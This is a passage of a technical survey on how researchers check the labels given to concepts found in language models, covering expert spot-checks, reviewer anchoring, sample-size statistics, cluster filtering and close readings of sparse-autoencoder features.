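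Comparing a label's scores on detection and fuzzing can show that it names the wrong property. A label that names the right words but not the situations in which they matter can still do well on fuzzing, where the judge only has to say whether the right words are marked. It will do worse on detection if those words are common, because they also appear in texts where the feature is inactive. For example, if a feature were active only when a model was checking a result, the label "the word 'check'" might do well on fuzzing, but on detection it would wrongly match sentences about a bank check or a check-in desk.

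## What expert spot-checks can establish

In most of the prediction tests above, a language model decides which items fit a label. The most common way to involve people is a spot-check, in which they review a small sample of the labels or the labelled items. Papers usually report the result as a single percentage, but its meaning depends on what the reviewers had to do.

A researcher could give a mathematics teacher any of three tasks for reviewing the toy taxonomy, which has labels for restating the problem, calculating and checking. In approval, the teacher sees a sentence with the model's label and says whether the label fits. In application, the teacher sees the sentence and the list of labels, but not the model's choice, and picks the best fit. In blind labelling, described earlier, the teacher names a cluster without seeing any labels.

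A model passes an approval check with any label the teacher finds acceptable. For sentence 8 ("That seems too large, so I should look at the units again"), the teacher would accept "Expressing doubt", "Judging the size of an answer" or "Attending to units". If an application task listed all three and they fitted equally well, the model and the teacher might pick the same one only a third of the time, even though the teacher would have approved the model's choice every time.

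Blind labelling is harder still, because reviewers can also use a list of labels to work out how the sentences are divided up. A teacher who has read "Restating the problem", "Calculating" and "Checking" knows to look at the purpose of each sentence. Without the list, the same teacher might look for a shared topic and name the cluster "algebra".

Careless reviewing also raises a model's score when reviewers approve labels, but lowers it when they choose from a list or write their own. A reviewer who approves everything gives the model a score of 100%, one who picks at random from three labels gives it about 33%, and one who writes down random names gives it almost 0%.

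### Approving the model's answers

Huang and colleagues asked reviewers whether they approved of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of the values expressed by Claude 3 and 3.5 models. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations in the main sample. The six reviewers instead read 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. The researchers told them to think of the values they would have listed themselves, then check that Claude's list covered these and that Claude had not read too much or too little into the conversation in its reasoning.

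The reviewers agreed with Claude's list of the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases and with its list of the user's values in 93.8%. Agreement was lowest, at 90.0%, for the response type, which Claude chose from seven options ranging from strong support for the user's values to strong resistance. The reviewers found it hard to tell mild support from strong support, since an assistant is meant to be enthusiastic anyway. More answers are acceptable for a list of values. For example, "helpfulness", which Claude found in 23.4% of conversations, would be hard to reject for almost any assistant reply.

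A reviewer's approval also may not show what they took a label to mean. When Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" describes the prayer, but Huang and colleagues doubt that one can call it a value of Claude's. Two reviewers could both approve the label but disagree about whether the value is Claude's.

The check covered only the step from a conversation to a list of values, not the later steps that sorted 3,307 values into 266 clusters and named them. The team edited the names by hand but reported no approval rate for the model's original names. The 98.8% is therefore good evidence that the values Claude listed can be found in the conversations, but not that people would recognise the clusters.

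Lee and colleagues did ask about the taxonomy itself. Four reviewers read 25 responses each, 100 in all, and answered four yes/no questions about every response:

- Are the detailed criteria that GPT-4o proposed plausible?
- Do the six broad criteria summarise the detailed ones sensibly?
- Is an analysis of the response relevant and reasonable when it uses four preset behaviours from earlier research (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal)?
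- Is the analysis relevant and reasonable when it uses the six broad criteria?

The reviewers said yes 92% to 97% of the time to the questions about the new method, and 51% of the time to the question about the preset behaviours. The lower figure shows that they were willing to say no.

It is weaker evidence that the preset behaviours are worse concepts. An analysis with the six criteria always produces a result, because the method places every response on one side of each criterion. An analysis with the four preset behaviours may find none of them in a response, and a reviewer could reasonably call that result irrelevant. If the reviewers saw the questions as the paper words them, they also knew which analysis used the preset list.

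The question about the six broad criteria is hard to answer because they replaced 4,057 detailed ones, an average of 676 each. A reviewer can judge whether the six suit the detailed criteria for one response, but can hardly judge whether they cover the thousands of others. The six were also the same every time, so 100 answers to this question are more like four people's opinions of six headings than 100 separate findings.

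### Applying a fixed list

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, wanted to train models to reason more briefly, so they needed to know what each step in a piece of reasoning does. They used simple rules to split the reasoning into steps, for instance at a sentence that begins with "However" or "Alternatively". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then gave each step one of five roles: backtracking, verification, exploration, clarification or conclusion. To check these labels, one person labelled 463 steps from 20 pieces of reasoning using the same definitions, and chose the same main role as Gemini for 88.9% of them.

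Chance explains little of this agreement. In one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems, the most common role was verification, at 30.9% of steps, and the least common was backtracking, at 7.9%. If Gemini and the person had each assigned roles at random in the proportions found there, they would have agreed on about 23% of steps. Correcting the observed 88.9% agreement for that chance rate would give a kappa of (0.889 − 0.233) ÷ (1 − 0.233), or about 0.86.

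Most of the disagreements concerned steps that had two roles, such as trying out an idea and drawing an intermediate conclusion. Gemini could give a step a second role, but the comparison used only the first. Xu and colleagues say that both answers are reasonable in such cases, so many of Gemini's answers would probably have passed an approval task.

The researchers' result is evidence that Gemini and a person can apply the same definitions in much the same way. Because the researchers chose the five roles in advance, they did not test whether a model would have found those roles in the data.

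Overall agreement could also be high even if agreement on one category is low. If 7.9% of the 463 steps were backtracking, that would be about 37 steps. Disagreement between Gemini and the person on half of these would lower overall agreement by only four percentage points. Yet the paper draws a conclusion about backtracking, whose share of steps fell from 7.9% to 4.3% after training, so readers would want to know the agreement for backtracking alone.

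### Naming a cluster without seeing its label

Blind labelling is rare. Venhoff and colleagues tried it on the 15 clusters they had found in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, one of the nine thinking models they studied. One annotator read example sentences from each cluster and wrote a title and description without seeing the ones o4-mini had written. Eight of the human labels matched o4-mini's exactly, six matched partly, and one did not match.

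Where the labels didn't match, the annotator's tended to describe the subject matter of the sentences, while o4-mini's described their function. For one cluster, the annotator's label was "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini's was "Applying Known Formulas". In the one outright disagreement, the annotator's label was "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and o4-mini's was "Stating Intermediate Results".

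Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's labels better in these cases because they wanted a taxonomy of reasoning functions. But their prompt told o4-mini to look for a shared function, so it might have named one for the first cluster even if the sentences had only physics in common. Sentences that fit only one of the two labels could show which is better. If the sparse autoencoder put a sentence that applies a formula from finance in the cluster, and left out one that estimates a weight without a formula, o4-mini's label would be better.

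The result also depends on what counts as a partial match. "Calculate physical properties" and "Applying Known Formulas" both involve working something out, but so do many other pairs of labels in a taxonomy of reasoning. A matching test would remove most of this judgement. A second person would try to pair the 15 human labels with the 15 model labels, with both lists in random order. Someone guessing at random would get one pair right on average, and four or more about 2% of the time.

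It is also unclear how high a score to expect, because two people would not always choose the same names either. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), two policy experts separately listed the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. One listed 14 topics and the other 21, and only eight were on both lists. The lists may differ partly because the experts read different interviews, and listing topics from scratch is harder than naming existing clusters. Still, a second person might not have done much better than eight exact matches out of 15.

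### What a small sample leaves open

Even with perfect reviewers, a sample leaves some uncertainty about everything outside it. The 98.8% that Huang and colleagues report is 79 out of 80. They give a margin of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, which taken literally would run from 95.5% to an impossible 102.1%. The size of the margin matches a Wilson interval, a standard method that keeps every true rate p for which the observed share p̂ would not be surprising:

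|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of checks. For 79 out of 80, the interval runs from about 93% to 99.8%. It extends further below the observed share than above it because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The same formula gives these ranges for the approval studies:

| What reviewers approved | Share | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's values (Huang and colleagues) | 79 of 80 | 93% to 99.8% |
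| User's values (Huang and colleagues) | 75 of 80 | 86% to 97% |
| Response type (Huang and colleagues) | 72 of 80 | 82% to 95% |
| New criteria, lowest result (Lee and colleagues) | 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% |
| Preset behaviours (Lee and colleagues) | 51 of 100 | 41% to 61% |

Sampling error clearly can't explain the gap between the last two rows. It could explain much of the gap between the first two.

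A simpler rule applies when reviewers find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)^n, which falls to 5% when e is about 3 ÷ n. Xu and colleagues, for example, also had a person check 50 pieces of reasoning to see whether Gemini had found the first step that gave the right final answer. The reviewer found no mistakes, but a true error rate of 6% would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty.

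These formulas assume that the checks are independent. The 463 steps in the application task came from only 20 pieces of reasoning, about 23 steps from each, and steps from the same piece are likely to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps per piece and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 463 steps would give as much information as about 144 independent ones, and the range around 88.9% would widen from 86–91% to 83–93%.

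A sample large enough to judge the items can still be far too small to judge the concepts. Suppose a taxonomy has 266 clusters of equal size and reviewers check 80 labels drawn at random. The probability that they miss any particular cluster is (1 − 1/266)^80, or 0.74, so they would miss about 197 of the 266 clusters.

Conversations in the study by Huang and colleagues contained four of the assistant's values on average, so 80 conversations would supply about 320 labels. If values were spread evenly across the clusters, 320 independent checks would still miss 30% of the clusters, and real values are much less evenly distributed. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04% of the time, so a sample of 80 conversations has at most about a 3% chance of including any given one of these.

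Errors can also be concentrated in a few clusters. If all the labels in five of the 266 clusters were wrong and the rest were right, 98% of the labels would still be right. Reviewers could find the bad clusters by checking the same number of items from every cluster. Thirty correct labels in a row from one cluster would make an error rate above about 10% unlikely there, but checking 30 items from each of the 266 clusters would take 7,980 checks.

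### From "experts approved the sample" to "the concepts match"

A larger sample would deal with only part of the problem. To get from a high approval rate to the conclusion that a model's concepts match those of experts, one needs all of these premises:

1. The reviewers judged the concepts themselves and not some earlier step.
2. The sample represents the whole taxonomy.
3. The reviewers would have rejected a wrong label.
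4. They would have reached the same view without seeing the model's answer.
5. Other qualified reviewers would have agreed with them.
6. They are the kind of expert that the conclusion is about.
7. The concepts they saw are typical of what the method produces.

A high approval rate supports the concepts a model induced only if the check concerned those concepts. The reviewers in the check by Huang and colleagues judged the extraction of values, so their approval doesn't support the clusters. The application task in *STOP* doesn't support induced concepts either, because a person had chosen the categories. The questions that Lee and colleagues asked about their criteria and the blind test by Venhoff and colleagues do concern induced concepts.

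Researchers can test whether reviewers would reject a wrong label by planting some. They could give a few items the label of a different cluster and mix these with the real ones. Suppose reviewers approve a share s of the right labels and a share f of the wrong ones. If t is the share of labels that are right, the approval rate will be

a = t × s + (1 − t) × f

and so t = (a − f) ÷ (s − f). If reviewers approve 90% of the labels overall, including every right one, but would also approve 60% of wrong ones, then only 75% of the labels are right. If they would approve just 10% of wrong ones, the figure is 89%. Labels from other clusters are usually easy to reject, so planted errors of this kind will tend to make reviewers look stricter than they are. A label that is slightly too broad would be a tougher test.

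### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect in 410 online workers. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support, and 20 labels written by community workers, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text identified as AI-generated, or as highlighted options on the screen.

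The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked unaided, and 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. With the majority's labels as the answer key, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions as plain text, even though its labels had not changed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect.

The workers who saw suggestions still seem to have paid attention. They took no less time than the others, their rate of mistakes on simple comprehension questions did not differ significantly, and they reported understanding the task better. But the suggestions could change a substantive finding. Unaided workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw plain-text suggestions applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would conclude that this was one of the more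 common motives for getting vaccinated.

People who adopt a model's suggested label may be correcting an oversight. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on labelling what short texts reveal about their speakers, gives examples of a model identifying things that people had missed. In one, annotators had not marked the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as coming from a vegetarian. But if people choose a label much less often without suggestions, their approval of it is poor evidence that they would have used that category themselves.

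Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts might be less easily swayed than online workers, but the earlier study by Choi and colleagues suggests that experts are still swayed. The two policy experts who listed topics unaided produced a combined list of 27. Two others, who were given a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, ended up with 12, mostly from the model's list, because they spent their effort merging and deleting suggestions and added few topics of their own.

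All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics and assigned these to the paragraphs of four other interviews, each working on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. They worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. GPT-4's assignments were right 44.0% of the time when judged against the unaided experts and 71.4% of the time when judged against experts who had seen them. The size of this difference is very uncertain because there were only four experts and four interviews. GPT-4's precision rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one interview, but only from 68.4% to 71.1% on another.

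Five of the 20 topics on the final list, including "Policing & Surveillance" and "Civil Society Advocacy", were missing from GPT-4's list altogether. Approval is an especially poor way to find such gaps, because a reviewer can approve all 22 topics on a list without noticing that another is missing.

To reduce anchoring, *WhoSaidIt* shows annotators the model's output only after they have made a first judgement. Researchers can then compare the model's output with each annotator's independent answer and see how often annotators change their minds. Huang and colleagues told reviewers to think of their own values first, for the same purpose. This is weaker if reviewers do not write their answers down, because they can adjust an unwritten answer without noticing. *STOP* does not make clear whether the annotator could see Gemini's labels during the application task. If so, some of the 88.9% agreement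 may be due to anchoring.

### Which experts, and how many

Anyone who claims that experts would recognise a concept should specify which experts. Huang and colleagues describe their reviewers as six independent annotators, and Lee and colleagues describe theirs as four evaluators. Xu and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues each describe their labeller only as a human annotator. None of these descriptions includes a field of expertise.

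An expert's field matters because people with different training divide up the same material differently. A physics teacher might call a cluster of sentences "mechanics", while a psychologist who studies problem solving might call it "recalling a rule". Both could approve the label "Applying Known Formulas", so an approval task would show no difference between them. Blind labelling could show one. The annotator who wrote "Calculate physical properties" may be an example of this difference.

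Researchers who study language models are convenient but risky reviewers. They already use words such as "backtracking" and "verification" for steps in a model's reasoning, and a labeller trained on a large body of text has probably seen these words in their papers. Their approval may show that the labeller has learned the field's vocabulary. It would be less surprising than approval from a mathematics teacher who had never come across the terms. Choi and colleagues chose experts who studied policy because the interviews were about policy.

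The number of reviewers matters as well as their background. None of the four spot-checks reports how often two people agreed on the same item, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a high approval rate reflects good labels or lenient reviewers. The 92% in the study by Lee and colleagues, for example, could mean that each of the four reviewers rejected two of their 25 analyses, or that three approved everything and the fourth rejected eight. In the second case, the result for a new group of reviewers would depend heavily on how many of them were as strict as the fourth.

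Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, shows what a second reviewer adds, although the texts are social media posts about veganism, not a model's outputs. Two experts in language processing and computational social science judged whether GPT-4o had assigned a suitable theme to each of 500 posts from X and 500 from Bluesky. They approved 78.4% of the themes on X and 89.8% on Bluesky, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82. If each approved about 84% overall, they gave the same answer for about 95% of the posts. The approval rates therefore depend little on which of the two did the reviewing, but reviewers from another field might have approved different shares.

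### Clusters that never reach the reviewer

Researchers often remove bad clusters before anyone measures their quality. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) report doing this in *BehaviorBox*, a method for finding kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on words in context and the probability each model gave to each word. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the words for a feature formed a coherent group, write a label, and check the label in a second round.

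The authors reviewed the results by hand, rewriting inaccurate labels where they could and discarding features whose words formed no coherent group or whose label fitted fewer than ten examples. They also removed words that the label did not describe from the features they kept. Because of this filtering, every remaining label fits every remaining member, so approval of the final list would provide little evidence about the method that produced it.

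The list for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 contains 13 of 3,000 features. To be listed, a feature had to be coherent and also show a clear difference between the two models, and most of the others could have been left out for lacking that difference. The length of the list alone therefore can't show how often the method finds a group that people would recognise.

This kind of editing is reasonable when the aim is to find ideas worth testing, which is how Tjuatja and Neubig present their method. To test some of these ideas on new text, they used the features that distinguished a Llama model from an OLMo model of the same size to predict which model would produce each of eight strings, such as tabs or commas, more often. They then had each model write freely and compared 500 texts from each. Six of the eight predictions were correct. Removing bad examples could not have produced this result,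 because the new texts played no part in that editing. The result supports the method's findings about how the models differ, but it doesn't show that people would divide up the text in the same way.

Discarding clusters before expert review can raise the approval rate. Suppose a method produces 100 clusters, of which 40 are recognisable. The researchers discard 55 of the other 60 and ask experts to review the remaining 45. If the experts judge perfectly, they will approve 40 of 45, or 89%. That is the right figure for someone who wants to use the published list, but the relevant figure for someone who wants to run the method on new data without the same editing is 40%.

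Both readers need to know how many clusters the researchers started with and why they removed some of them. Islam reports part of this. On X, the first clustering produced 359 clusters, and 232 remained after GPT-4o rejected incoherent ones and the system merged those that overlapped. Separate counts of rejected and merged clusters would be more informative than the total, because a rejected cluster counts against the original clustering, while a merged one may have been recognisable but redundant.

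## Case studies of individual labelled examples

An approval rate of 90% means that reviewers rejected one label in ten. The rate doesn't show whether those labels were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong property, so someone has to read the items to find out which remedy each label needs.

Reading individual examples can also show that a low score doesn't always mean the model was wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe features of their own internal activity, and a judge compared the descriptions with existing labels written by another model. People then read 100 cases that the judge had scored zero. More than half of the zeros came from a poor existing label (43.5%) or an error by the judge (11%). Only 27% were plain mistakes by the trained model, and another 18% involved features so rarely active that there was little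 evidence of what they represented.

### Four ways of choosing the examples

The choice of examples largely determines what a reader will conclude about a label. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 sentences of mathematical reasoning, and the labeller has called it "Checking an earlier result". The model interrupts its own line of thought in all 1,000 sentences, but it does this to check a result in only 600 of them. In the other 400, it reconsiders the question or tries another method. A reader who sees only examples from the 600 will probably conclude that the label is accurate.

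| Items chosen | Typical sentences | Impression of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest members | "Wait, let me check that product again." | Exactly right |
| Random members | "Hold on, is 84 correct?" and "Wait, does 'between' include both ends?" | Right about six times in ten |
| Borderline members | "Hmm, so 84." | Too vague to judge |
| Apparent counterexamples | In the cluster: "Wait, a table would be quicker." Outside it: "Putting x = 7 back into the equation gives 28, as it should." | About the wrong property |

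The most common choice is to show the strongest members, which are the sentences on which the feature is most active or those nearest the centre of a cluster. These also make the label look most accurate. If 60% of the members are checks, ten random members would all be checks only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), so even a small random sample would probably reveal the problem.

Borderline members, which only just belong to a cluster, show where it ends. They can make a good label look bad, since most useful categories have unclear edges. Apparent counterexamples are members that the label doesn't fit and non-members that it does fit. Here they suggest a better label, "Interrupting a line of thought", which covers the sentence about the table and excludes the one about x = 7. But because the tester searched for misfits, their number can't be used to estimate how often the label is wrong.

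Some researchers now combine these methods. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labeller read up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range of activation. The judge then saw up to 50 other examples from across that range and 50 random texts on which the feature was inactive. A harder version of the test used texts on which the feature was inactive but a similar one was active, so a slightly overbroad label was more likely to fail.

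### The interpretability illusion in BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic warning about strongest examples. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

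The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the Quora dataset were questions about what various songs meant. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, they began with a date and described an event, and in the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron confidently, but the three lists would have led to unrelated labels.

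To find out how general this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen it. A set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mix of all the neurons), or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. The annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

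Both annotators also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions. A random direction is an arbitrary mix of neurons and is unlikely to represent a concept, yet its strongest examples looked as meaningful as a real neuron's. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to where BERT places sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so if one sentence is extreme in some direction, similar sentences usually are too, and they tend to share a subject or a form. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and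 another 1.6, which suggests that some people see patterns more readily than others.

Some connections between neurons and words were real. For about 1.6% of the pairs the team examined, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as activation rose in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The team could see these connections only because it looked at the whole range of activation in several collections. The paper's main recommendation is to test on more than one collection.

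The recommendation still applies to features from sparse autoencoders. Van der Ben and colleagues scored each feature by how well a judge could use its label to predict its activation on each word. When they did this on two collections of general web text, the ten best features in one overlapped with the ten best in the other no more than expected by chance. They point out that a feature may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code simply because it is specialised, but that can't explain the result for two collections of general text.

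### Searching for counterexamples

A reader who sees only a cluster's members can't tell what the cluster leaves out. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missing members. They had GPT-4.1-mini read 15 texts that activated a feature, without seeing its label, and write ten similar ones. They measured how many of the ten activated the feature. Among 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

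To check whether the new texts were similar enough to a feature's real examples, people compared them without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. A label such as "watermelons" can therefore fit every member of a cluster even though the feature does not activate on many other sentences about watermelons.

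Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were much more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had often interpreted such features as reasoning features. For 45% to 90% of them, depending on the model, layer and data, inserting a few words that the feature responded to into ordinary text was enough to raise its activation.

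For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature responded to and tried to separate that pattern from reasoning. It wrote ordinary text that contained the pattern and paraphrased real reasoning to change the wording but keep the meaning. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

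Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind, and the search ended once it had three successes of each. A feature could therefore fail this test and still track reasoning in most naturally occurring text. But about three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds of five attempts of each kind, so the exceptions were not hard to find. The results are good evidence that "reasoning" is the wrong label for these features, but they don't measure how often the label would mislead someone.

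### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe a program that helps experts read individual features and then extends their judgements to thousands of others. They tried it on a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the program had 20 texts that activated it, five from each quarter of its range of activation. It also had labels from three language models, with three automated scores for each label. The expert's task was to put every feature into one of five categories:

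| Category | What the expert finds | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels describe what the texts share | No fault |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Labeller |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | Labeller |
| Noisy activation | The texts share no clear pattern | Sparse autoencoder |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Sparse autoencoder |

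A better prompt might correct a label that misses a prefix, but no prompt can produce a good label for texts with nothing in common.

The work has three stages. The expert first compares pairs of similar features and removes those that split a concept arbitrarily. Next, the expert checks whether the labels of each remaining feature match its texts. Lastly, the expert decides what went wrong where they don't match. At every stage the expert judges a few dozen cases, and a simple classifier learns from these judgements and sorts the rest. The program suggests typical cases first, then cases near the classifier's boundary, and finally cases on which several classifiers disagree.

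Three researchers with experience of such features each worked for about two hours. They gave a final category by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features, less than 1% of the total. After classifiers sorted the rest, 45% to 51% of the features were well-explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. The researchers' results differed much more for the rare categories. "Missed syntax" contained 70, 1,187 and 820 features, based on only three, six and four hand-labelled examples respectively.

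One author, with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and without seeing the experts' answers, later labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. Averaged over the five categories, the experts' judgements had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against these labels, while the classifiers' labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. This comparison puts the classifiers at a disadvantage because the program had steered the experts towards ambiguous features. Even so, the totals for the rare categories are too unreliable to use.

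Reading the examples revealed a failure that the scores did not show. Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by a fixed rule that used only the automated measures. The rule identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labelled 58% of them well-explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifiers' labels, identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

### Four features read closely

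Each case in the study rests on one expert's reading. The clearest case involves two features, 13143 and 13256. The texts for feature 13143 contained words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while those for 13256 contained only the word "state". Each feature's labels described its own texts accurately, so an expert who read either feature alone would have approved them. When the expert read the two together, feature 13143 seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The expert called this incoherent splitting, which the next section discusses in connection with the number of groups.

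The labels were thus accurate for the texts shown but a poor guide to new ones. Someone told that feature 13143 responds to words beginning with "sta" would expect it to respond to "state", which it does not. The program showed only eight texts per feature at this stage, too few to establish that "state" is the only exception. The feature might also fail to respond to "status" or "start". Writing sentences with each of these words and running them through the model would test this directly, but the program had no way to do so. Another of the experts asked for this capability.

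The same expert could find no common idea in the texts for feature 582 and turned to the phrases that the three labellers agreed on, which included "careful examination of records". The expert reread the texts with this phrase in mind, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the labels. A person who was asked only whether the phrase sounded reasonable might well have accepted it. The published account doesn't quote the texts that didn't fit, but readers can check the judgement on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

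A different expert read "missing", the suggested label for feature 10361, before reading the texts, and rejected it after finding few matches. In the last stage, the expert looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the category to well-explained. The expert reversed two other judgements in the same way.

Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, because this expert had read the suggested labels before the texts. The two experts who read the texts first did not show the effect. In this account, the paraphrases express the idea of something missing, so the expert's first judgement was wrong. The expert may have been looking for the word "missing" and overlooked other ways of saying the same thing. Anchoring could also lead an expert to see a suggested idea in texts that don't share it. Blind labelling of the same texts would help to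 rule that out.

### One reasoning trace divided in two ways

A case study can also compare a whole sequence of labels with an independent reading. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it solved mathematics problems. They trained a small network to compress the model's internal activity at each token into 128 numbers, so that each set of numbers would help predict the next. They grouped these states into 64 clusters, merged the clusters into 12 groups, and had GPT-5.4 name the groups from examples.

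The main example is a problem about an inequality with four possible answers. GPT-5.4 received the text of the solution, without the groups, and described the model's progress as nine states. The authors then matched the two accounts:

| GPT-5.4's states | Groups of internal states |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Conversation scaffolding |
| Problem-parsing | Problem restatement and setup |
| Strategy selection, local computation, self-correction | Symbolic transformation, alternating with exploratory search |
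| Structure discovery, confidence-building | Enumeration and verification |
| Answer selection | Case analysis, exploratory search, local conclusions |
| Presentation | Final-solution exposition |

The most interesting agreement between GPT-5.4's description and the model's internal states is in the middle of the solution. The model's output interrupts a polynomial expansion with a question about whether 6 has already been added, and then continues. GPT-5.4 described this as a brief self-correction, and at the same place the internal states moved to the "exploratory search" group and back.

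The match is looser than it first appears. Only three of the nine states have a group to themselves, and these come at the beginning and end of the solution, where almost any answer would have instructions, a problem and a final presentation. GPT-5.4 also separated choosing a method from carrying it out, which the groups did not do. The authors knew both accounts when they matched them, and GPT-5.4 had named the groups, so some shared vocabulary is expected. A stricter test, like the one suggested earlier for blind labelling, would have someone match the group sequences for ten solutions to GPT-5.4's ten descriptions.

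Ustaomeroglu and Qu also show the results of other methods on the same solution. When they clustered the raw activations, a simpler compression of them, or the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the group changed every 2.2 to 2.6 tokens on average, often in the middle of a phrase. It changed every 4.6 tokens with a sparse autoencoder trained to change more slowly, and every 7.3 with their own method. Longer runs make a sequence easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, since a rule that changed the group every 50 tokens would produce even longer runs. A comparison with raw activations averaged over neighbouring tokens would help, but the paper includes one only in a different experiment.

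The main example was chosen fairly. It was the first solution drawn at random from those held back for testing, and the paper also shows the next three. In a separate test on 100 solutions, one model described the reasoning from the text, another described it from the group sequence alone, and five judges rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The main example scored 6.60, somewhat above the new method's average of 5.74. The slower sparse autoencoder averaged 4.86 at best, and the ordinary one 3.52. All five judges ranked the new method first, but their average ratings for it ranged from 4.00 to 6.82, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

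### What a case study can support

A single well-documented case can show that a kind of failure exists. If further tests confirmed that feature 13143 doesn't respond to "state", that would show that checking labels one at a time can miss faults. A successful case can show that a match is possible, but only if the match would have been unlikely without a real connection. A convincing theme isn't enough, because random directions in BERT had convincing themes too.

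Individual examples don't show how common a success or failure is, because that also depends on cases the reader may never see. Poor labels accounted for 43.5% of the zero scores, which is not the share of all labels that were poor. The 82 insensitive features out of 1,347 give a rate, but Tian and colleagues first excluded about four fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled, mostly because the features were rarely active or did not respond to shortened texts. Even a random sample of a handful of cases would have a wide margin of error.

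van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers name the text collection and the labeller, explain how many examples they used and how they chose them, and report how stable the scores are across repeated draws. For a case study, a reader should also ask:

- How many cases did the researchers look at before choosing this one, and what was their rule for choosing it?
- Do the examples include weak members and non-members, or only the strongest members?
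- Can readers see all the examples, including those that didn't fit?
- Did the person read the examples before seeing the label?
- Would a random group of items, or a simpler method, have produced an equally convincing story?
- Did anyone write new examples on which the label and a plausible rival would disagree, and run them through the model?

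## How the number of groups affects labelling accuracy

Every method of sorting a model's outputs needs a number of groups, or a setting that determines it. Someone who sorts the twelve toy sentences into two groups might label the groups "Restating the problem" and "Solving the problem". Almost anyone could apply these labels correctly, but "Solving the problem" covers both calculations and checks, so a researcher can't use it to measure how often the model checks its work.

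With six groups, each of the four checks might have its own label: "Repeating a calculation" (sentence 3), "Substituting a solution" (6), "Checking the units" (8) and "Trying a smaller case" (11). These labels describe what the model is doing in much more detail, but they are easier to confuse. "Let me put x = 3 back in, since I may have multiplied wrongly" fits "Repeating a calculation" and "Substituting a solution" about equally well, so two careful readers could choose different labels for it.

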